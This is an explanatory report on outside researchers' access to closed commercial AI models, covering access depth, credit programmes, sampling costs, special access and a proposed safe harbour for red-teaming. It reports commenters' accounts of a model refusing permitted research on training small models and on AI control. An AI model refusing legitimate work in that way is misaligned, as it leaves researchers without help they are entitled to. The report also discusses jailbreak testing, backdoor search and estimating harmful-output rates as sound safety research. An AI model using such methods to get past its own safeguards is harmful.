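# How outside researchers get access to closed commercial AI models

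## What outside researchers need from a closed model

A trained large language model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, look inside it and alter it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 and Alibaba with Qwen2.5. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models on servers they control. They sell access to these models through chat products and through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send requests to the model and receive its outputs. A model available only in these ways is a closed model, and the company that develops it and sells access to it is the provider.

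A researcher who has downloaded a model can study it without anyone's permission and run the same experiment on the same weights five years later. Studying a closed model means working through an interface that the provider built mostly for paying customers. The provider decides which version of the model researchers can use, what the interface returns besides text, how many requests an account may send, and whether the account exists at all. It can change any of this from one week to the next. The provider therefore partly determines what outsiders can find out, even when it takes no interest in their research.

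There is also a safety argument for this kind of control. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) point out in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that once weights are public, they spread worldwide and nobody can recall them, whereas a provider can restrict or close an interface. They also consider the distinction between open and closed too coarse, and describe access by which part of the model someone can reach, what they may do with it, and which group they belong to. For example, a government institute and a doctoral student may have very different access to the same closed model.

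### Second-party and third-party research

An external researcher is anyone who studies a model without working for its provider, such as an academic, a journalist, or an employee of a nonprofit evaluator. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) credit outsiders with some of the most striking findings of algorithmic bias. For instance, the US government's regular tests of facial recognition software did not measure differences between demographic groups until an outside audit called Gender Shades drew attention to them. The tests then found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times as likely as white men to be misidentified.

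Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, classify evaluations by the evaluator's relationship to the provider. They call in-house evaluation first-party, contracted evaluation second-party, and research without any contract with the provider third-party, with grey areas throughout. An evaluator whom a provider engages to test an unreleased model does second-party work, even if the report is critical. A student who tests the public product through an ordinary account does third-party work. Older auditing terms differ, which causes some confusion. As Raji and colleagues describe them, a third-party audit is one by an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose, and their example is a nonprofit that Facebook engaged in 2018. What a company calls "third-party testing" may therefore be second-party work in Longpre and Appel's sense.

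A researcher without a contract may still lack independence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) requires that evaluators can choose their methods, interpret their results and report them without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure supplier. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat their tests, and to continue testing over time. A researcher who relies on a provider's free credits meets these conditions only in part, because the provider can withdraw the credits.

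Third-party evaluation has advantages that companies cannot easily get by contracting evaluators. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists a far larger pool of possible evaluators, expertise that companies lack, the absence of a conflict of interest, and speed. It cites an external audit by Behzad and colleagues of gender and race bias in LinkedIn's talent search, which complemented the company's own evaluations. But third-party evaluators have limited access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products, and when an assessment uses anything else, the developer can substantially influence its timing, scope and publication. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies.

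### Depth, information and time

A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a log-probability is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to a possible next token. Activations are the intermediate values inside the network as it processes a particular input. Gradients show how a small change in the weights or the input would change a chosen measure of the output. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data. The usual terms for how much of a model a researcher can see come from software testing.

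| Depth of access | What the researcher can do | Methods it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated searches over prompts, attacks developed on another model |
| Grey-box | Also read log-probabilities, change how the model picks tokens, or fine-tune on their own data | Direct estimates of an output's probability, attacks that use those probabilities, fine-tuning to draw out latent abilities |
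| White-box | Also read and change activations, compute gradients, and fine-tune towards any objective | Gradient-based attacks, attacks on internal states, interpretability (the study of how a model works inside) |

Papers differ on where grey-box access ends and white-box access begins. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) counts all fine-tuning as white-box, while *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box. The later division fits commercial practice better, since customers can fine-tune some closed models without seeing their internals. White-box research also does not require the provider to hand over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which researchers can run any computation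 on the model but cannot copy its weights.

The depth of access does not determine which version of a model a researcher can test. Charnock and colleagues list under black-box access several things that ordinary customers don't get: snapshots from different points in training, the raw chain of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers), and a helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. An evaluator with these can learn much more than a customer, although both only send inputs and read outputs.

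Researchers also need information about the training data, the product's configuration, and the provider's own test results and safety measures. Without it, they often cannot interpret what they measure. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may show only memorization. If the model declines to answer, the cause may be hidden instructions that the provider places before every conversation, or the model may be unable to answer.

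The last dimension of access is time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. That is enough time to run existing tests, but seldom enough to design new ones or repeat those that failed. Charnock and colleagues combine depth and information into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, intended as a common scale for access arrangements.

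### Structured access and the 2023 study

Structured access refers to a range of arrangements between publishing a model's weights and showing nothing. The term comes from *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022), which proposed that developers offer "controlled, arm's length interactions" with their systems instead of distributing them. The developer restricts what users may do and prevents them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or copying the system. The aim was to keep dangerous capabilities out of general circulation while leaving safe uses available. The idea soon attracted people who wanted to study models, because an interface that withholds the weights can still return log-probabilities or run a researcher's experiment on the activations if the provider builds it to do so.

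In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager examined what an interface to a closed model would have to offer outside researchers. They collected 66 AI safety papers, 30 from five AI organisations and 36 that cited those, and recorded which models each paper studied and what access it used. They also interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 37 papers from private firms, 26 studied models that the firm had built. Only one of the 18 academic papers had such access, while ten used downloadable models and five used an API. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone.

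A sample drawn from AI companies' publications over-represents people who already have access, and published papers do not show the projects that nobody started. The interviews partly fill this gap. Seven of the 12 interviewees, all mainly academics, said that access often decided whether a project went ahead. Eight complained of missing information about models. One author had attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, and learned after publication that the model had never had that training.

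Bucknall and Trager concluded that limited access was stopping some research, and that missing information was limiting what researchers could conclude from the research they could do. They found plain sampling was enough for many evaluations of the time, though perhaps not for those of future models. Interpretability research needed the most access, and they thought it might become crucial to safety testing if its methods matured. They recommended a "research API" with log-probabilities, fine-tuning, more information, continued access to older versions, and families of related models for comparison.

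These findings describe the GPT-4 period, when interpretability researchers worked mostly on toy models and lost little by being excluded from the largest ones. The conclusion about sampling is the most outdated. By 2026, Charnock and colleagues were arguing that black-box tests for dangerous capabilities cannot give high confidence because sampling covers too few of the possible inputs.

### The least access that four kinds of study need

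An auditor can test for bias with only black-box access, by sending many requests that differ in one detail, such as the name on a job application, and comparing the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that AI systems suit this method because an auditor can easily query them repeatedly. However, an audit that finds no bias is weaker evidence than one that finds it. As Casper and colleagues warn, a system may pass simple statistical tests while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs for exactly those cases.

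Strictly speaking, a capability test also needs only black-box access, but which version of the model it needs depends on the capability. The public API is enough for testing translation or arithmetic, if the evaluator can afford enough samples. Testing whether a model can help with a chemical weapon requires a helpful-only version with the safety filters off, because refusals and filters hide what the model can do. The evaluator should preferably also see the raw chain of thought, which helps to tell a refusal from a real limit. Fine-tuning the model on suitable data gives a better estimate of the upper bound of its capability.

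Searching for hidden behaviour is harder. A backdoor, for example, is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and an outsider who does not know the trigger would have to guess it. Casper and colleagues judge black-box methods unreliable for this kind of search. It needs at least grey-box access to have a reasonable chance, because fine-tuning can bring out a latent behaviour and log-probabilities can show a tendency that has not yet appeared in any sampled text. White-box access is much better, since gradients indicate which changes to an input make the behaviour more likely.

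Researchers who study internal representations might test whether a model encodes the truth of a statement separately from what it writes. They need white-box access because they must read the model's activations and change them to check that the supposed representation affects the output. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought this kind of research required full code access. Another believed researchers could run some of these experiments without seeing the actual numbers.

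### A worked example

Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request once in 10,000 tries. If the tries are independent, the probability of seeing no harmful answer in n samples is 0.9999ⁿ. To see at least one with 95% confidence, a researcher needs this to fall to 0.05, so that

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000.

Those 30,000 samples are only enough to see the behavior once. Estimating its rate with a standard error of 10% would take about a million samples. Both figures are for a single request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, and taking 30,000 samples for each would require about 9.4 million in total.

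Rare failures of this sort are common enough to matter. When Angell and colleagues took one answer per request from Llama-3.1-8B, always choosing the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer, without any trick in the prompt. Plain sampling with n samples can't measure rates far below one in n. Wu and Hilton (2024) observe in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the estimate is then almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

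With log-probabilities, one version of the problem becomes trivial. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the request and the tokens before it:

log P(output | request) = Σ log P(tokenₜ | request, token₁ … tokenₜ₋₁).

The researcher submits the request and the output of interest together, and a single pass through the model gives the log-probability of every token in that output, which are the terms of the sum. An output of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.63, has a probability of 0.63²⁰, or about 1 in 10,000, and one pass can measure this in place of 30,000 samples. This requires an interface that returns log-probabilities for tokens the researcher supplies. Some interfaces return them only for text the model generated, or only for the few most likely tokens. Providers have a reason to limit access, because log-probabilities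 can reveal details of a model's design.

Researchers usually want the probability of a class of outputs, such as harmful answers, and seldom that of one exact output. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of all its members, but there are far too many wordings to list, and a person or program has to read each text to decide whether it belongs. If a class with probability 1 in 10,000 consisted of a million paraphrases with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ each, the exact probability of any one paraphrase would understate the danger by a factor of a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Anthropic, faced a choice between two methods when they measured how likely a model was to explain how to make dangerous chemicals. Scoring one fixed sentence took little compute but might not reflect the chance of useful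 instructions in general, while repeated sampling came closer to that chance but took much more compute.

With deeper access, researchers can estimate the probability of rare answers from fewer samples. Angell and colleagues altered a model's activations to make harmful answers frequent and sampled from the altered version. To correct for the alteration, they weighted each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. About 500 samples sufficed for probabilities near 1 in 10,000. They used models with downloadable weights. To do the same on a closed model, an outsider would need white-box access, or at least fine-tuning to build an altered version another way and log-probabilities to weight its answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from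 the original model and repeatedly shift sampling toward partial answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. An outsider could in principle do this through an API that allows a caller to resume an answer from the middle.

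## Free credits and special access for individual researchers

Most external researchers use a closed model through an ordinary paid account. Providers charge for every token sent to or received from the API, so a study that needs many samples can be expensive. Several providers therefore give selected researchers credits, which pay for API use up to a fixed amount. Credits make black-box research cheaper, but they don't give researchers any more access than paying customers have. A few people have had deeper or earlier access, through a one-off call for applications or a contact inside the company.

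### The standing credit programmes

OpenAI reopened its Researcher Access Program in February 2025, and R&D World still listed it among the company's offers to academics in July 2026. The table compares its terms with those of Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program and Google's Gemini Academic Program. The terms come from OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* and Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*.

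| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits | Up to $1,000, valid for 12 months | $1,000, more in rare cases | No stated amount; higher rate limits as well |
| Eligibility | Affiliation with an academic institution, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research | Work on AI safety or alignment; no stated affiliation requirement | Affiliation with an academic institution or academic research organisation |
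| Review | March, June, September and December; credits follow in four to six weeks | First Monday of each month | Monthly |
| Topics favoured | Alignment, fairness, societal impact, interpretability, misuse, robustness, interdisciplinary work | Safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority | Evaluations, scientific discovery, embodied AI, emergent capabilities, multimodal models |
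| Exclusions | Non-public models; exemptions from usage policies | Non-public models; fine-tuning; exemptions from the usage policy; other fields of research | Applicants without an academic affiliation |

All three programmes are open only to people in countries where the provider offers its API. OpenAI is especially interested in applicants with little money or institutional support, but its timetable is slow. Someone who applies just after the March review waits until June for a decision and then up to six weeks for the credits, so the whole wait can exceed four months. The credits stay with the account and institution named in the application, so a researcher who changes university has to apply again.

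Anthropic decides faster but gives applicants less explanation. It sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week and reserves the right to reject any of them for any reason. It does not notify rejected applicants, so anyone who hears nothing after the monthly review has to assume they were turned down. Google reserves the right to refuse or withdraw credits.

The programmes fit some safety research badly. OpenAI invites proposals on how people could misuse its API, yet holds grant recipients to the same usage policies as everyone else. Anthropic's enforcement team acts when the rate of violations in an organisation's prompts passes a threshold, and a study that sends one harmful request 30,000 times would almost certainly exceed it. To avoid this, researchers who work on jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) can apply to Anthropic's bug bounty programme, and people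 who already collaborate closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption for them.

Google's invitation to researchers has also changed. In October 2025 it suggested fine-tuning Gemini and examining log-probabilities. A copy from June 2026, kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026), has the same terms for credits but mentions neither. The change may be only editorial, since the documentation still had a page on tuning, but a researcher planning grey-box work could no longer rely on the invitation. Google has also offered PhD students up to $1,000 in research credits through a separate Google Cloud scheme. Applicants submit a proposal and a cost estimate and usually get a decision within six to eight weeks, according to Google's *Application guidelines*.

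Other companies have offered less. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared seven AI companies and found no mentoring or funding for outside safety researchers at Meta or xAI. Meta's most capable models were then available for download, so researchers needed computing power more than credits. xAI had released only the weights of an older model, Grok-1. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, had a programme of subsidised API access in August 2024.

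OpenAI spends far more on researchers who use its models for other work than on those who study them. In July 2026, it promised 100,000 academics free ChatGPT seats as part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside research (*Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*). Axios reported that the first seats were roughly equivalent to a plan that costs $200 a month (*OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*, 2026). At that price, a year's access is worth about $2,400 per person, while a project that studies the models can receive at most $1,000. The seats don't include API credits, so they are of little use for automated testing.

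More than 13,000 people applied in the first round, and OpenAI allocated 10,000 seats by lottery among the eligible applicants. In November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* raised the target to 200,000 researchers and offered 50,000 new grants, first come, first served, for the cheaper Plus plan. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, applicants must be faculty or postdoctoral researchers with a recent publication in one of seven fields. These are all in the natural sciences, mathematics, computing or engineering, so a sociologist who studies chatbots is not eligible. Within those limits, though, a lottery or a queue gives the company less say over individual projects than reviewing proposals would.

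### What $1,000 buys

The study described earlier needed about 30,000 samples to catch a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 tries. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, gives the price of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model on general sale, as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. With a request of 200 tokens and an answer of 500 tokens, the study costs

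30,000 × (200 × $8 + 500 × $40) / 1,000,000 = $48 + $600 = $648.

A $1,000 grant covers this and leaves $352. Using the same model to judge whether each answer is harmful adds $168 for reading the requests and answers, plus the cost of writing the verdicts.

However, Fable 5.2 always reasons before it answers, according to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), and the customer pays for the reasoning as output. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, the bill rises to $3,048. The grant does not cover the bill if reasoning and answer together average more than about 790 tokens. That is not much for this model, which produced 275 million tokens at its highest effort setting to complete a standard set of tests, while the median model produced 73 million, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

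Larger studies are out of reach even when the model does no reasoning. Estimating the behaviour's rate to within 10% takes a million samples, which would cost $21,600. Running 30,000 samples on each of the 313 harmful requests in the benchmark that Angell and colleagues used would cost about $203,000. The original study would cost only $162 on a cheaper model, at the median prices that Artificial Analysis reports ($2 and $10 per million tokens), but its result would be about that model. A $1,000 grant pays for a pilot study, or for one carefully chosen measurement on a flagship model.

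### The 2024 survey of six providers

In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) examined OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection, with support from the Mozilla Foundation. They read the companies' policies and interviewed external researchers, mostly in March and April 2024, and updated the company comparison that August. They picked these six partly because each had some arrangement for researchers or some way to report harms, so the survey probably shows the more cooperative end of the industry.

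Harrington and Vermeulen's central finding is that the providers are gatekeepers. Applicants usually had to disclose their research plan and background. Harrington and Vermeulen accept these as reasonable screening criteria, but point out that they also let a company pass over legitimate projects that don't suit its priorities. A published list of favoured topics may influence what researchers propose. The selection processes were opaque and perhaps understaffed, and earlier work had reported a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into the company's programmes.

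This finding still holds. In each of the credit programmes above, the provider sets the topics and decides which proposals to accept, and Anthropic now formally requires researchers seeking an exemption from its usage policy to have a contact inside the company. The evidence of bias in selection is weaker. The survey shows that a company could turn down inconvenient research and that researchers suspected favouritism, but it has no figures comparing accepted and rejected proposals.

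Harrington and Vermeulen found that automated testing needs many samples and high rate limits, which shuts out researchers without funds. At the time, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection offered subsidised access, and OpenAI took four to six weeks to review an application. OpenAI now reviews applications quarterly, so the wait is usually longer. As calculated above, a standard grant still doesn't pay for large studies of a flagship model. Some providers also gave credits through the US national research resource.

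The finding on usage data is now the most out of date. In 2024 none of the six shared any information about how people used their models. Researchers wanted it to decide which risks to study, since a failure matters more if it occurs in a common kind of conversation. OpenAI has since published some aggregate figures, for example that about 1.3 million people use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics each week, sending about 8.4 million messages. OpenAI did the analysis itself and chose what to count. Outsiders can't use these figures to work out how often people ask for medical advice or how often the answers are wrong.

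Because users expect their conversations to stay private, Harrington and Vermeulen suggest that companies share them only with vetted researchers under strict privacy controls, or that volunteers donate their own records. Donation doesn't depend on the provider's cooperation, and researchers can use the donated records to check the provider's figures. OpenAI, meanwhile, reserves the right to analyse how participants in its academic programme use ChatGPT and to publish the results in aggregate.

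### Model versions and repeatability

Harrington and Vermeulen also found that most of the six providers did not make model versions clear or stable enough for reproducible research. Google did best, offering stable versions of Gemini and announcing in advance when it would discontinue them.

A measured failure rate applies to one version of a model in one configuration. Suppose a researcher finds three harmful answers in 30,000 samples and publishes the result. A year later the provider retires that version, and a second team sends the same request to its successor 30,000 times and finds none. The successor may be safer, or the first researcher may have misjudged the three answers. The second team may also have missed harmful answers by chance, because a true rate of one in 10,000 would yield none in 5% of such studies. More samples from the old version would soon settle the question, but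 outsiders cannot take any once the provider has withdrawn it.

With saved transcripts, other researchers can read the three answers and decide whether they are harmful, but they cannot check how often the model gave such answers, try a slightly different wording, or compute a log-probability the first researcher did not record.

Researchers may have little time to study a model before it is retired. According to TrustList, Anthropic has said that it will retire Fable 5.2 no sooner than 9 November 2027, a year after its release. A project that starts six months after the release and then spends another six months in peer review could be published just as the model becomes unavailable. A minimum retirement date lets researchers plan, which is an improvement on the situation in the survey, but it falls short of the continued access to older versions that Bucknall and Trager recommended in 2023.

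Even a fixed version of a model can behave differently from month to month, because the provider can change the components around it. Harrington and Vermeulen mention filters in the image generators DALL-E and Gemini that added text to users' prompts to make the people in the images more diverse. A filter can also change which model answers. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 essay, some users reported that when Anthropic released the first version of Fable that year, they were switched to another model, Opus, after their requests tripped Fable's safeguards. Researchers who miss such a switch will mix samples from two models.

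### Exceptions for chosen people

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI invited external experts to test it. Harrington and Vermeulen report that OpenAI later acknowledged its selection leaned towards English-speaking academics in the United States, Canada and Britain. Other outsiders obtained the GPT-4 base model, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Researchers can use a base model to see what that further training adds or conceals. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* recalls that OpenAI gave out access liberally and that a Slack message was enough to get a key. Most outsiders weren't interested, because the finished model was much more useful. The same commenter says providers were far less generous with helpful-only models.

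In 2023 OpenAI also let a few academics, including the computer scientists Jacob Steinhardt and Daniel Kang, fine-tune GPT-4 while that feature was still experimental, so outsiders could test whether a customer could train the safeguards away before the feature was open to every customer. OpenAI later turned some of this special access into a product. By July 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted, it was selling a form of fine-tuning based on reinforcement learning through its public API.

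Anthropic gave Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, employee-level access to its models. This was the only case the Future of Life Institute listed for Anthropic when it looked for companies that gave safety researchers deep access to their models. Such an arrangement can support experiments that no credit programme allows, but it depends on the company's trust in a particular person, and another researcher who doubts the results can't demand the same access to check them.

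In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety and security researchers to apply for access to its next frontier models before release (*Early access for safety testing*). It wanted new evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and controlled demonstrations of serious harm that widely used models could not yet cause. Applications closed on 10 January 2025. Anyone in the field could apply, so personal contacts mattered less than in the other cases, although OpenAI still picked the participants. OpenAI said the scheme did not replace its formal safety testing.

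Outsiders cannot easily count these exceptions because some recipients don't disclose them. Commenters on *Model access for third-parties* disagreed about whether recipients should. Some argued that disclosure makes the recipient a target for hackers and leads other groups to pester the company for the same treatment. Others replied that a company can easily refuse such requests, and that if evaluators don't discuss their access, nobody learns when it is inadequate.

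### The argument for closing the access gap

*Model access for third-parties* is mainly about access for using a model, whereas the access described so far was for studying one. Its author expects AI to do a growing share of research, so that what an outside safety group achieves will depend on which model it can use. The essay defines the model access gap as the difference between what employees of a leading AI company can use and what outside safety researchers, auditors and similar groups can use. The author wants the safety community to make closing this gap a top priority, and suggests that doing so might be more valuable than increasing the outside groups' staff tenfold. The proposal does not extend to the general public, rival companies or governments.

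The essay names five possible causes of a gap, starting with the one its author expects to be most severe:

1. The company never releases its best model.
2. It releases the model months after its own staff began using it.
3. The public version has safeguards that do not bind the staff.
4. Prices or rate limits keep outsiders from running the model at the same scale.
5. Outsiders cannot fine-tune the model for their own tasks.

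A fixed delay in access can put outside researchers at a growing disadvantage. Let U(T) be the factor by which the best internal model speeds up research at time T. Outsiders whose models lag by a period δ get a speed-up of U(T − δ), so their disadvantage is U(T) / U(T − δ). This ratio stays constant if U grows exponentially and rises if U grows faster than that. Using a forecast called the AI Futures model, the essay puts the speed-up in software research in February 2029 at 84 for insiders and 9 for outsiders three months behind. By May 2029 the figures are 1,700 and 84, so the disadvantage has grown from about 9-fold to about 20-fold. The author thinks this overstates the gap, because outsiders mostly do work that AI speeds up less than software. The figures also depend on the forecast, and with only exponential growth, a three-month lag would put outsiders at no greater disadvantage in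 2029 than it does now.

On the first cause, the author gave perhaps a 10% chance that the models of mid-2026 would be the last generation that almost anyone could buy. A commenter objected, asking how AI companies could keep their revenue growing without selling better models. The author answered that existing models might find enough new customers, or that governments might provide money. So far the evidence favors the commenter, since Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on general sale in November at a 20% lower price than its predecessor. There could still be a gap, because a company's staff may be using better models than the ones it sells.

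The third cause may already matter more than the essay's author believed. The author had not seen safety researchers complain that refusals were blocking their work, but several did so in the comments. One described the cybersecurity safeguards as a huge problem for research on controlling untrustworthy models. Another could not get Fable to help with experiments on training small models, and suspected that the company was motivated more by competition than by safety. A third had run similar experiments for about two million tokens and was never blocked. These are anecdotes from the first days of a new model, but they show that outsiders can buy a model and still be unable to use it for their research. With the 5.2 generation, Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms, according to TrustList. Fable has safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is for approved organisations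 in security and the life sciences, fields in which most safety groups do not work.

Another commenter agreed with the essay's thesis but thought it neglected the study of models, for which fine-tuning and access to internals matter much more than for everyday use. Those forms of access also carry more risk for the company, since a fine-tuning interface can leak trade secrets or help someone remove safeguards. The commenter expected the added risk to be small if far fewer outsiders than employees had access. A different reader welcomed less public access as a step towards an eventual pause in AI development, but agreed that safety groups should have access.

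The hardest practical problem is that outsiders have little to bargain with. The author's draft follow-up had the working title "I can't think of good interventions for ensuring third-party model access". Senior employees at AI companies had advised outside groups to improve their security so that nobody could steal a model through them, but the author doubted that this would be enough. Anthropic first shared Mythos through Project Glasswing, and *Model access for third-parties* describes the project's partners as organisations with critical computer infrastructure, so a safety group would not have qualified however good its security was.

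## Account bans and the proposal for a research safe harbour

Anyone who studies a closed model through an account, with or without free credits, has agreed to terms that forbid much of what a safety test involves. Providers' usage policies prohibit requests for content such as malware, hate speech and weapons instructions, and often prohibit attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Researchers have to make these requests and attempts to test whether the safeguards work, and a monitoring system can't easily distinguish them from a criminal's. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it said that it used automated systems and human reviewers to detect misuse, and that violations could lead to warnings, suspensions and bans.

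### The Midjourney suspensions

In December 2023, Reid Southen, a film concept artist, found that version 6 of the image generator Midjourney readily produced near-copies of scenes from films. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who later wrote about the problem with him, says that Midjourney retaliated the same day. According to The Decoder, Southen said that the company had banned his account, deleted images from it and removed him from its group on the chat platform Discord. Further suspensions followed, without warning or explanation. Midjourney gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. The company also blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop people from opening new accounts.

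Midjourney also changed its terms to threaten legal action or a permanent ban against anyone who used the service to try to violate intellectual property rights, according to DailyAI's *Midjourney V6 criticized for being too good at copying* (2023). This wording could cover someone who deliberately reproduces a film scene to document the flaw. Most of what is known about the suspensions comes from Southen himself, but the new terms were public.

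### The 2024 proposal

The main proposal for preventing such cases is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which has 23 co-authors, including Southen. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. It withholds most of the details to protect the researchers, so the number of suspensions is unknown. It also reports that OpenAI often enforced its policy laxly.

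They were also concerned about research that people avoid for fear of a ban. Some researchers may test milder attacks than the ones they consider important, or share their findings only with close contacts. The evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. As they acknowledge, it also leaves out anyone the risk had deterred altogether.

The proposed safe harbour is modelled on one in software security, where many companies promise not to punish good-faith research that keeps to stated rules. Under the proposal, AI companies would offer researchers a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical safe harbour against account suspension. Both would cover tests for any output that the usage policy prohibits, as well as tests for conventional security flaws.

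Under the legal safe harbour, the provider promises not to sue or threaten researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It treats their access as authorised and waives any terms that would forbid the research. If someone else sues them, it states that the research was done in good faith. In return, researchers test only the systems in scope, avoid harming users, and leave other people's data alone. They report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Most importantly, the provider must not be the sole judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time.

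A promise not to sue doesn't help a researcher whose account the provider has closed, so the technical safe harbour covers accounts too. The provider would make reasonable efforts not to penalise research accounts, and would reinstate those it suspended by mistake. It would also promise not to restrict research merely because the results may hurt the company.

Someone then has to decide who counts as a researcher. Longpre and colleagues would prefer providers to delegate this decision to universities, nonprofits or the US national research resource. Each partner would approve its own researchers, give them access under its API keys and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already acted as this kind of intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could accept very few partners or leave out its critics.

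For providers unwilling to delegate, the authors sketch a system of registration and appeals:

1. Before testing, researchers register their names, API key, affiliation, goals and timetable, and list the sensitive topics on which they expect to violate the usage policy.
2. When an account triggers an alert, the provider looks for a matching registration. If there is none, it can suspend the account.
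3. If there is one, the provider checks whether it recognises the institution, whether the violations fit the registered topics and dates, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules.
4. If it still has concerns, it can suspend the account, but it then contacts the institution or the supervisor and gives its reasons.
5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who applies published criteria within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

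Southen would have failed this system's affiliation check unless a university or nonprofit had sponsored him, because he is an artist and the paper lists him without an institution.

Longpre and colleagues also compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None of the seven had a full safe harbour for research beyond security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere had partial protections, and OpenAI had widened its own after reading a draft of the proposal. Three of the seven paid outsiders for reporting security flaws. Two explained in some detail how they enforced their usage policies, and two gave users some reason for blocking a request. OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process. This is evidently not enough by itself, since Midjourney suspended the most researchers. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and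 colleagues, February 2025) still found no major developer with comprehensive protections.

### What US law forbids

In the United States, a researcher who breaks a provider's terms may also worry about hacking law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and allows companies to sue over the same conduct. If breaking the terms of service counted as exceeding authorised access, sending a prompt that the terms forbid could be a federal crime.

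Two court decisions make this reading hard to defend. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to test job sites for discrimination by creating fake profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. A federal district court in Washington held that breaking a public website's terms would not in itself violate the act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he had the right to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. Under this decision, people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as files or databases.

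By the same reasoning, a researcher who sends forbidden prompts from a valid account is using the service the account is meant to provide. Some risk remains, because other courts need not follow *Sandvig*, and the Supreme Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits. Researchers who return under a new name after a ban are in a weaker position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company violated the act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

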